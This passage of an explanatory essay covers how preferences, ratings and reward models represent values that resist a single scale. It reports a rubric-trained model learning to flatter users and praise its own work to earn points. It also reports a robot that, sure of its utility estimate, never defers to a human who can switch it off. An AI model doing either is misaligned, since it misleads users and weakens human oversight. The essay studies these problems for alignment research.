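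Other psychologists dispute parts of this. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts their assumption that people draw a preference at random for each choice with another way of analysing the data. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people predictably violate his majority test. A changing transitive order could produce those violations, as the professor's does. But Ranyard and Taylor derive them from a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, while a mixture of arbitrary orders doesn't predict which violations will occur. *Risky decision making*, however, reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, did not reproduce his pattern.

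Even if the defenders of transitivity are right, a preference order that keeps changing is awkward for value learning. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a fixed score. If someone picks A over B two times in three, and B over C two times in three, the odds multiply to 4 to 1, so the model predicts that they will pick A over C 80% of the time. The professor does so only 33% of the time. A model fitted to all her choices would give the three places equal scores and predict a 50% chance for either option in every pair, although anyone who knew the day of the week could predict her choices perfectly.

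Mara's preferences may change in the same way between reading a payslip and eating dinner at her father's house. An assistant that tracked her circumstances could predict her choices well by using a different preference order for each. But it couldn't tell from how often she makes each choice which order, if any, expresses what she judges better. The most frequent order would only reflect the circumstances she is in most often.

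### A common currency in the brain

For economists, having a utility function only means choosing as if one were comparing numbers. Some neuroscientists make the stronger claim that the brain actually converts food, money and other goods into a single signal, a "common currency", and compares the amounts. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) reports that a few brain areas appear to encode values on a common scale. Its analysis of earlier studies points mainly to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the brain, behind the forehead.

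*Where our brain computes value* (2009) describes an experiment in which people made real decisions about buying food, other consumer goods and gambles for money while lying in a brain scanner. Activity in one brain area correlated with how much they valued an item, whichever category it belonged to.

Food and money can activate the same brain area without being valued on one scale. The scanner averages over many neurons, so some neurons in that area could respond to food and others to money. Activity could also rise at different rates for better snacks and better gambles. If the signal is a common currency, a snack and a gamble that are each worth $3 to someone should produce about the same activity.

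Some critics doubt that the brain computes values in many of these situations. It may instead learn directly what to do, by strengthening the tendency to repeat actions that turned out well. Some reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the reward each action will bring, while others adjust the probability of each action without such estimates. Mara may take the 8:10 train because taking it before got her to work on time, without her brain having stored a value for the 8:10 or the 8:40. The critics argue that direct learning and other alternatives can explain nearly all the supposed evidence for learned values. They want researchers to establish that people are valuing the options in a task before asking how the brain computes those values.

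Even if the critics are right, people could still have utility functions, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require the brain to store values. A common signal for snacks and gambles also doesn't show that Mara can rank a salary against a promise.

If there is such a signal, it is mainly useful for predicting choices. A smoker's craving would presumably raise the value signal for a cigarette even if he judged himself better off without one.

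### A few inherited signals

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, argues that human motivation must be fairly simple, because small genetic changes can usefully adjust behaviour only if motivation passes through a few simple signals. Hunger and the comfort of company would be natural candidates, though the essay doesn't argue for particular signals. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few such signals, an observer has only a few weights to learn.

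The essay supports this with a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's work on learning from demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, then

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, with a probability of failure of at most δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Number of features | Looking about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | Looking about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) |
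|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 210 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would be close to hopeless, and that inconsistency, usually seen as a problem for value learning, may be a welcome sign that the brain has compressed them. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer may be enough, so a huge result doesn't show that learning is impossible. Google Maps learned its much larger reward function from far fewer trips than the formula would give, and still improved its routes, although without the formula's guarantee. Even the small numbers in the table are far more than Mara's assistant could collect from her alone.

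The argument also assumes that simple signals lead to simple values. One commenter on the essay replies that a brain trained by simple signals can still learn complicated values from complicated experience. The commenter points out that a language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among its internal activations, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. Similarly, a simple liking for company may have helped Mara become attached to her father, but that liking doesn't include what she now thinks she owes him.

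Ten signals would amount to one scale only if the weights between them stayed fixed, and at least the weights on food and water change with hunger and thirst. The essay proposes a test of whether about ten dimensions drive a person's values. If they do, predictions of her answers should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. A good result would be encouraging for predicting her answers, but it wouldn't show that the model had captured her judgements.

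## Proportional judgements, shared rating standards and learned rewards

The assistant learns from each comparison only which of two plans Mara preferred on that occasion. It could learn faster by asking her for numbers, such as how good a plan is out of ten, or how much worse it would be to miss her father's birthday than an ordinary Sunday. People are quite good at answering such questions, but they often judge things relative to a reference, so two people who agree completely can give different numbers because their references differ.

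### Judging by ratio

In the 1950s S. S. Stevens, who had proposed the four types of scale, developed a method known as magnitude estimation. An experimenter plays a sound and tells the listener to count its loudness as 10. The listener then gives other sounds numbers in proportion, so one that seems twice as loud gets 20. Psychologists call the reference the modulus. Stevens found that the answers roughly fit a power law:

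perceived strength = k × (physical strength)ⁿ

The constant k depends on the modulus, and n depends on what people are judging. For loudness, n is about 1/3, so a sound needs about eight times the energy to seem twice as loud (Read the Sequences, *Unbounded Scales, Huge Jury Awards, and Futurism*). This holds for both faint and loud sounds.

People also judge punishments by ratio, which is why Fiske's theory counts a proportionate sentence as market pricing. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describe a case against BMW, which had sold an Alabama doctor a repainted car as new. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded him another $4 million in punitive damages. A state court cut the punitive award to $2 million, but in 1996 the US Supreme Court found even that grossly excessive, partly because it was 500 times the loss.

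It isn't always clear what a punishment should be proportionate to. Many economists would divide the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it. On this view, if only one victim in four wins compensation, a company that loses in court should pay four times the harm, because otherwise it would profit from carelessness. Most people don't think this way. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes experiments in which the chance of detection made no difference to the damages people chose, and a strong majority rejected judges' decisions to reduce penalties because detection was likely. So an assistant that has learned only that someone wants "proportionate" penalties can't tell whether to adjust them for the chance of detection.

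Ratios also affect how people value saving lives. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When 15,000 people were at risk, the median answer was 9,000. When 290,000 were at risk, it was 100,000. Someone who cared only about the number of lives would still have answered 9,000 for the larger group, and someone who cared only about the share would have answered 174,000. The median fell between the two, so people seem to care about both, or at least answer as if they do.

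A utility function can represent judgements of this kind if the outcomes include the reference, here the number of people at risk. It can also use logarithms to turn ratios into differences, so that going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds as much utility as going from £40,000 to £80,000. Whether it should represent these judgements is a harder question. In another of Slovic's experiments, one group rated their support for airport equipment that would save 150 lives, and another group rated equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives. Support was 10.4 in the first group and 13.6 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 20. Yet nobody who saw both descriptions would think it better to save 147 people than 150.

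### One at a time or side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee attributes results like this one to the difference between separate evaluation, where people see one option, and joint evaluation, where they see the options together. In a 1996 experiment, he asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries ($27 against $19).

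Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a second option to compare them with. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. Similarly, 150 lives could be many or few, but 98% is clearly close to the maximum.

The two main ways of collecting data for a reward model differ in the same way. An annotator who rates answers one by one evaluates them separately, and one who picks the better of two evaluates them jointly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers from language models. The preferences inferred from the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since an annotator can give two answers the same rating but prefer one when she sees both. But annotators also tended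 to give higher ratings to answers packed with information and to prefer the more accurate answer when they compared two, which resembles the pattern with the dictionaries. A false claim is presumably easier to notice next to an answer that contradicts it.

Comparing the dictionaries side by side helped people judge them, because the number of entries matters to anyone who will use the book. But Hsee and Jiaying Zhang later argued that joint evaluation can also mislead people by exaggerating differences they will never notice afterwards, because they will live with only one of the options. If Mara compares two flats side by side, an extra four square metres may decide the matter, though she would have been equally happy in either. For the job, she needs to consider the options both together and separately. Comparing them shows her what she would give up, but she will then live with one choice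 without the other beside it.

### Shared outrage and scattered dollars

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), a study of punitive damages, provides the best evidence on how the choice of scale affects people's answers. A 1997 paper by the same researchers gives a less technical account of the study.

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid each $35. The participants read short descriptions of ten cases in which an injured customer had sued a company. The researchers varied the size of the company, and in four cases also how badly the customer was hurt, which made 28 versions. In every case the court had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third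 group decided how many dollars the company should pay in punitive damages.

People from very different backgrounds agreed closely on the ratings. The researchers averaged the punishment ratings for each version within groups such as men and women, rich and poor, or black, white and Hispanic participants, and correlated the averages. The median correlation was 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Women gave slightly more severe punishment ratings than men, by about 0.4 points, but ranked the cases in almost the same order.

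Averages over large groups hide a lot of individual variation, and a real jury has only a few members. So the researchers simulated juries:

1. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 people's answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict.
2. They repeated this with new draws, as if different juries had tried all the cases again.
3. They correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts.

They did this for 60 sets of juries of each kind, and report the median correlations.

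| What the jurors decided | Agreement between juries of 12 | Agreement between juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case with the highest punishment ratings, which involved a large company and a serious injury, the median simulated award was $2 million, but the middle 95% of awards ranged from $500,000 to $15 million. Juries that set dollar awards agreed more with juries that rated punishment (0.51) than with one another.

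Sunstein and colleagues explain the scatter as "scaling without a modulus". The dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no upper limit, and nobody tells the jurors what a moderately bad case is worth, so each has to choose a reference amount. Suppose one juror awards $200,000 and another awards $10,000 in the same case. If the first then awards $500,000 in a worse case, we can expect about $25,000 from the second. Both jurors judge the worse case to be two and a half times as bad, but a company would pay twenty times as much under the first juror's awards.

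The order of each person's awards supports this. According to Read the Sequences, the case that people were judging explains 49% of the variation in punishment ratings but only 6% of the variation in dollar awards. Replacing each award with its rank among that person's awards raises the second figure to 51%. People therefore agreed much more on how to rank the cases than on how many dollars to award.

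Using ranks would also help if a few enormous awards were distorting the results, so the improvement doesn't prove that the reference amounts are arbitrary. A juror who awards $10 million may sincerely believe that a large company won't notice anything less. *Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) maintains that such scatter occurs even when there is no reason to think people disagree about anything meaningful. That seems right for ratings of the brightness of lights, where the numbers have no further use, but it is less obvious for awards of money, because the amount affects the company that pays it.

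The study was also limited to cases about injuries to consumers, and the researchers expected less agreement between groups on, for example, civil rights. Exxon funded the study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, although according to the paper the company bears no responsibility for the conclusions. And the simulated jurors never talked to each other. In a later study of about 3,000 people that Sunstein describes, groups of six discussed cases and reached unanimous verdicts. Discussion made lenient groups more lenient and severe groups more severe, rather than just moving them to the median, and it raised the dollar awards. In 27% of cases, the group awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. One group, whose members had initially favored awards between $200,000 and $10 million, settled on $50 million.

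The bounded ratings have a drawback too. People agreed about which companies deserved more punishment, and roughly where each belonged between "none" and "extremely severe", but proportionate punishment also requires knowing how many times more one company should pay than another, and the ratings can't establish that. For large companies, the case with the highest ratings averaged 5.14 for punishment and a milder one averaged 3.27, or 1.6 times as much. The median awards were $2 million and $300,000, nearly seven times as much. We can't say that the ratio between the ratings is the true one, because it would change if the same scale ran from 1 to 7.

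The researchers proposed letting juries rate punishment and then converting the ratings to dollars with a formula fitted to everyone's answers. In 25 of the 28 versions, this came closer to the median award of all participants than asking a jury for dollars did, and the typical error fell by more than half. This makes awards predictable, which matters for fairness. But the formula relies on dollar amounts from the same people who couldn't agree on them, and the median of many arbitrary reference amounts is stable but not necessarily correct. The 1997 paper considers having experts write the formula instead, but they would still have to decide how many dollars each rating is worth.

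Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that when jurors, or people surveyed about the value of public goods, give dollar amounts, they are expressing attitudes more than economic preferences. Mara may be doing the same if the assistant asks what a missed visit is worth in pounds and she answers "£10,000". Her answer would then mean "a great deal", and the assistant shouldn't compare it with a salary.

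### Pooling the scores of two raters

Reward learning can run into the same problem. Suppose two raters both judge the quality of three answers to be in the ratio 1:2:4, but use different reference numbers.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Second rater | 50 | 100 | 200 |

If both raters score all three answers, the averages are 30, 60 and 120, which preserve the correct order. But annotators usually see only a small part of the data. If the first rater scores only the best answer and the second only the worst, the pooled data contain a 40 for the best and a 50 for the worst. A reward model trained on these scores learns the wrong order, even though the raters agree about how the answers compare. Mara could cause the same error by herself if she rated some plans when she was cheerful and others when she was gloomy.

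One repair is to rescale each rater's scores, for example by dividing them by her average. If both raters have scored all three answers, their scores become identical. But if the second rater saw only bad answers, dividing by her average would make them look ordinary. It is safer to have everyone score the same reference answer, or modulus, and divide by that score. If both raters have scored the middle answer, the first rater's 40 becomes 40/20 = 2 and the second rater's 50 becomes 50/100 = 0.5, which restores the right order. References also help when people set amounts of money. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people first saw typical awards or a few similar cases.

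Rescaling can also remove real differences. If women in the Texas study rated companies more severely because they took the risks more seriously, adjusting everyone to the same average would erase that difference. This does no harm if a system uses the scores only to rank answers, but it matters if the system acts on a fixed threshold, such as refusing any request that people rate as too dangerous.

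A second solution is to ask raters for comparisons. Both raters can say they prefer the best answer to the worst without a reference number. But each comparison records only which answer the rater prefers, so someone who thinks the best answer is four times as good as the worst gives the same response as someone who thinks it is slightly better.

Neither ratings nor comparisons are clearly better in general. Zhilin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same answers to test the two methods fairly. On this matched data, neither method was clearly better, and their best reward model used both. Their annotators were trained and had written guidelines, so private reference points probably affected these ratings less than most.

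### What a Bradley–Terry score measures

If comparisons contain only an order, the differences between reward scores must come from somewhere else. They come from how consistently people choose. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that people choose x over y.

| How often people choose x | Odds | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
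| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The scale therefore measures how consistently a person chooses, which is not the same as how much the choice matters to them. Suppose Mara picks an email without a spelling mistake over the same email with one 99% of the time, but picks a plan that protects her Sundays over one that pays more only 60% of the time. On the scale, the gap between the emails is 11 times as large as the gap between the plans. She wavers over the plans because a lot depends on the answer, whereas the spelling question is easy.

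Suppose the assistant must choose between an email that protects Mara's Sundays but contains a mistake and a flawless one that gives them up. If it adds up the gaps, the flawless email scores 4.19 higher, and the model predicts that Mara would choose it 98.5% of the time. She would presumably be horrified by that choice. The assistant could find this out by asking her to compare the two emails, and the model would then have to change to fit her answer. But no set of comparisons covers every combination, and for the others the model relies on the assumption that people waver only when two options are close in value.

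A different problem arises when everyone always prefers x. No finite gap in scores is large enough to fit the data perfectly, so the fitted gap depends on how long training runs and on any penalty for large scores. If everybody notices an improvement, their choices are the same whether it is trivial or vital.

Training also treats the scores as if they measured preferences between gambles, because it maximises their average. Mara was indifferent between staying and a gamble with a 70% chance of the new job with her visits and a 30% chance of losing both. Suppose that in simple comparisons she picks the job with her visits over staying 90% of the time, and staying over losing both 90% of the time. The two gaps are equal, so staying gets a score halfway between the other two. A system that maximises the average score would then accept the gamble for her with only a 60% chance of the job, although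 she would refuse it. Differences on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale come from choices between gambles, while differences on the Bradley–Terry scale come from how consistently someone picks one option over another, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

Only the gap between two scores means anything, because the zero is arbitrary. In the smallest reward model that Christian and colleagues tested, "LOVE" scored 4.56 as the greatest thing ever and "love" scored 4.34. The gap of 0.22 means that the model expects people to prefer the capitals about 55% of the time, but the ratio, 1.05, tells us nothing. (Ratios do mean something if we first raise e to the power of each score, but what they measure is the odds of being chosen.)

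Learned reward scores usually have a separate zero for each prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every such comparison unchanged. So an answer that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt that scores 1. This is the same problem as with the jurors, but between prompts instead of people. It does little harm in training, where the system only has to choose among answers to the prompt it has received, but a developer who discards every answer below a fixed score may discard difficult prompts along with bad answers.

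### Rubrics

The third repair is to give all the raters the same criteria. In 2025, several groups began training language models on rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria, each worth a number of points. A second language model usually checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the points the answer earns.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, uses shared rating standards on a large scale. For 5,000 conversations, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria, such as whether the answer tells someone with alarming symptoms to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. People can agree much more easily on whether an answer mentions an ambulance than on what overall score it deserves.

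Training on such lists has produced moderate gains. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared training on rubrics with training on a single overall rating from a language model. Rubrics improved *HealthBench* scores by up to about 30% relative to the single rating, and scores on difficult science questions by much less. They also helped smaller models judge answers more as people do, which is some evidence that a shared standard improves agreement. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a separate checklist for each instruction. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved a model on all five of their tests, typically by a few percentage points. Since language models also grade many of these tests, part of the gain may come from learning what such graders score highly.

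Systems also learn to satisfy the listed criteria without improving in other ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their model had started to open answers by flattering the user and close them by praising its own work, because this earned points. They had to add a rubric to discourage it. They also found that training the model on strict instructions and creative writing together made it worse at both than training on each separately, which suggests that the criteria conflict.

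Rubric points need as much care as any other score, because the zero point depends on how many easy criteria the author includes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives percentage grades as an example of a ratio scale, on which a student with 90% has done twice as well as one with 45%. But suppose two answers earn 90 and 45 points out of 100, and the author adds a 10-point criterion that both meet, such as writing in complete sentences. They now have 100 and 55 points out of 110, so the first score is only about 1.8 times the second.

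The weights matter more. Suppose a rubric for Mara's plans has three criteria, and two people write different points for them.

| Criterion | First author | Second author | Does the job meet it? | Does staying meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sees her father every week | 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Her income rises | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| She can swim in the sea | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

Staying wins by 5 to 4 with the first author's points, but the job wins by 5 to 3 with the second author's. Even if every rater checked the same boxes, their agreement would be no evidence for either set of points. Commensuration happens before any rater sees a plan, when the rubric's author decides how much income makes up for a weekly visit. Similarly, whoever writes the conversion formula decides how many dollars a punishment rating is worth.

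Authors often choose the weights quickly. Gunjal and colleagues sorted their criteria into "essential", "important" and "optional", with fixed weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Two optional criteria and one important one therefore outweigh an essential one, which is probably not what most people mean by "essential". They also tried giving the judging model the whole list and having it produce a single score without adding up points, and this did better overall. That may be because good judgement about a whole answer isn't a weighted sum. But the judging model still puts the criteria on a common scale, and it does so internally, where the process is harder to inspect.

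Written weights at least let Mara see the exchange rate and object to it. She could also compare a few whole plans, and the assistant could look for weights that reproduce her answers. If she prefers staying, the second author's points are wrong for her. If she can't say which plan is better, the totals from both rubrics are more definite than her answers justify.

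## What reward learning does with values that do not fit one scale

Comparing whole plans doesn't remove this false precision if Mara has to pick one every time. A screen with only two buttons records each answer as a win for one plan, whatever she thinks. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins into scores, even if she can't rank the plans, ranks them differently from one evening to the next, or picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

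### A gap that looks like a tie

Suppose the assistant asks her many times to choose between the new job and staying, and she must pick one each time despite her preferential gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models one way she could decide. She has two utilities, here prosperity and family. For each choice, she draws a weight at random from around her usual one and picks the option with the higher weighted sum of the two.

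If Mara's weights on prosperity centre on 0.5 and lie between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time, the earlier scores for her options lead to these choices:

| Choice | How often she picks the first |
|---|---|
| Job or staying | 50% |
| Improved job (£500 more) or staying | 55% |
| Improved job or job | 100% |

From the first row alone, the learner gives the new job and staying equal scores, as it would for identical posts at two branches of one firm. An assistant that maximises the score acts on any difference, however small. If either employer then offers £500 more, the assistant tells her to choose that employer, even though £500 wouldn't be enough to decide the matter for Mara.

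Training on all three pairs in equal numbers doesn't help. If the plain job and staying had equal scores, the improved job would have to beat staying as reliably as it beats the plain job, so no set of scores fits the table. The best fit scores staying between the two jobs. It predicts that Mara will pick the improved job over staying 72% of the time, and staying over the plain job 67% of the time. The learner now ranks all three options in a strict order, although Mara has a preference about only one pair.

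Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person who chooses in this way looks, to an observer who assumes a single utility function, like someone who makes random mistakes. If her weights don't vary much, the chance that she picks x over y is approximately

P(x over y) = Φ(lead / (spread × conflict))

The lead is x's advantage at Mara's usual weight, and the spread is the standard deviation of her weights. The conflict is the difference between x's advantage on one value and its advantage on the other. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. The job scores 4 points higher than staying does on prosperity and 4 points lower on family, so the conflict is 8. The conflict between the two jobs is only 0.1. Mara therefore seems 80 times as noisy in the first comparison as in the second, though she makes no mistakes in either.

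How reward learning handles conflicting values affects whether an assistant keeps consulting Mara. In one formal analysis, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person who can switch it off. If the person never makes mistakes, leaving the decision to her is never worse for the robot's goal of serving her. If she does make mistakes, and the robot treats its estimate of her utility as exact, leaving the decision to her is never the best choice. In 1,000 simulations of a person whose choices were noisy, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never left the decision to them. Such a robot could stop consulting Mara because it mistakes the conflict between her values for carelessness. Benavoli and colleagues show that the problem disappears if people can answer that two options are incomparable.

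The paper's conclusion that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start" goes further than its proof. The proof assumes that the robot ignores its own uncertainty and that people settle forced choices by drawing a weight. But forced answers can make conflicting values look like error even without the assumption about the robot.

Mara's choices do contain a clue that the scores leave out. If the job and staying were equally good, £500 should have moved her choices from 50% to nearly 100%, but it moved them only to 55%. This is the small-improvement argument in terms of frequencies, and like the original, it can't distinguish a gap from ignorance. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare options with limited attention, and writes the log odds of choosing x over y as

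log odds = default + attention × (value of x − value of y)

An even split of votes can mean that the values are close, or that a large difference is hard to notice, as when one of two fluent answers contains a subtle error. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a small difference that people see clearly produces the same votes as a large one they barely notice.

Response times might help reward learning detect values that do not fit one scale. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to pick the bar closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. These comparisons always had a correct answer or an exact tie, so it's unclear whether response times could also reveal a preferential gap.

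### Two frames of mind in one set of answers

Now suppose Mara can rank her options whenever the assistant asks, but the standard she uses varies. In 60% of comparisons she has just been thinking about her career, and in 40% about her family. The assistant doesn't know which she has been thinking about. She also now has a third option, which is to take the new job four days a week and spend a whole day every week with her father.

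| Plan | Value when thinking about career (60%) | Value when thinking about family (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job, full time | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| New job, four days a week | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Staying | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

If the assistant only asks her to compare the two versions of the new job, she picks full time in 60% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score. The four-day week has a much higher average, because it is almost as good for her career and far better for her family, but the comparisons don't record how much better one plan is than the other.

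Next, the assistant adds staying as a third option and asks about all three pairs equally often. Mara chooses full time over staying 60% of the time and always chooses the four-day week over staying. The win rates add up to 1.4 for the four-day week, 1.2 for full time and 0.4 for staying. The four-day week therefore moves into first place, although Mara's preference between it and full time has not changed. The fitted scores predict that she will choose the four-day week over full time 58% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time.

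*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this result. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, including their frame of mind, the criterion they were applying and, in pooled data, who they are. It proves that when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

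Training raises an option's score if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the score if it wins less often, so the scores settle where predicted and actual wins match. Since every option is compared with the others equally often, an option with more wins must end up with a higher score.

Counting wins put the best plan first here, but only by luck. Suppose that when Mara thinks about her career, the four-day week is worth 0.1 to her instead of 0.9. Its average value falls to 0.46, below the 0.60 for full time. But she still ranks the plans in the same order in each frame of mind, so she gives the same answers and the learner still ranks the four-day week first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

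They also find that the learned order matches the order of the averages if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently for each one. Ordinary lapses of attention may roughly fit this condition. Mara's frames of mind don't, because thinking about her family lowers the value of full-time work and raises the value of the four-day week.

The averages may prove little, since they assume that a point of career value equals a point of family value. If the two share no unit, there may be no correct average to recover. This hardly matters in the first version of the example, because a point of career value would have to be worth nearly seven points of family value before full time had the higher average. In the second version, the order of the averages depends much more on the exchange rate, and the comparisons contain no information about it.

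Even without frames of mind, uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but B's win rates add up to more than A's (1.28 against 1.20), so the learner ranks B above A. For a chatbot, C could be an answer that is obviously worse than B but whose faults are hard to spot next to A. Developers who add many easy comparisons of this kind to their data could change which good answer the learner ranks highest.

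### Choices that run in a circle

Suppose Mara compares three holidays on one criterion at a time, using price, distance and weather equally often. She ranks them A, B, C on price, B, C, A on distance and C, A, B on weather, so she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. As with the professor's three meeting places, the learner gives all three the same score, so its predictions are wrong for every pair. Xing states that a single score can reproduce all the choice probabilities if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every circle of options. Here each step adds ln 2, or 0.69, so the total is 2.08.

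Some researchers therefore replace the score for each answer with a score for each pair. In the general preference model of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), every answer gets a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. In the simplest version, with two numbers per answer and arrows of equal length, the log odds that x beats y are

log odds = k × sin(angle from x to y)

where k is a constant. Swapping x and y changes the sign, as it should. If the arrows for the three holidays are 120 degrees apart and k is 0.8, each holiday beats the next one around the circle two thirds of the time, which matches Mara's choices.

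The simple version has trouble with ordinary rankings, though. If a fourth holiday is better than all three, its arrow would have to be less than half a turn behind each of them, and no direction meets that condition because the three surround the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists allow such a winner in some cases, but that no fixed length is enough for every possible circle. They add an ordinary score to the arrows:

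log odds = r(x) − r(y) + the circular part

The fourth holiday can then have a high score r while the arrows represent the preferences among the other three. On artificial data of this kind, the models first learned which answer beat the rest, then learned the circular preferences among the others. The combined model learned the best answer faster than a model with arrows alone and was more accurate by the end of training.

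These tests show that the models can represent circular preferences, but they don't show that people have them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* uses circular data built from a public set of answers rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers looked for three answers where A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty, and counted this as a circle. Someone who switched criteria between questions would answer like that, but here the researchers chose which criterion to use for each comparison.

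A general preference model can learn how often Mara picks each holiday, but not that price, distance and weather explain her choices. It also doesn't determine which holiday the assistant should book. Researchers usually treat this choice as a game and look for a strategy that wins at least half the time against any other. For the three holidays, that strategy is to pick each with a one-in-three chance. An assistant that knew what Mara cared about on this trip could book the best one.

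The change of method can also make things worse. In the example with the two frames of mind, the Bradley–Terry learner correctly put the four-day week first, but full time wins the game because it beats each of the other plans 60% of the time. A general preference model follows majorities between pairs, and majorities, like wins, don't reflect how much is at stake. The model doesn't help with preferential gaps either. It can represent all three percentages for the two jobs and staying, but the improved job still beats staying 55% of the time, so it wins the game outright.

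### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The best-studied conflict in reward models is between giving users what they ask for and refusing dangerous requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

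| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness did. The learner had no information about which criterion the annotator had used, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous question could still earn a high score. These figures are from 2023 and developers have since changed their methods, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the models' age.

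Later results are less clear evidence of a conflict. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 models judge answers to real users' questions. On the hardest test, which was to rank the best answer above several others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score for helpfulness, 70.5%, but only 51.8% for harmlessness, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and 68.2%. So a good judge of one value can be a mediocre judge of another, and an overall score would hide this. But the weakest models were weak at both, which suggests that much of the variation came from general ability. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4 decided which answers counted as better, agreeing with human judges only about three quarters of the time.

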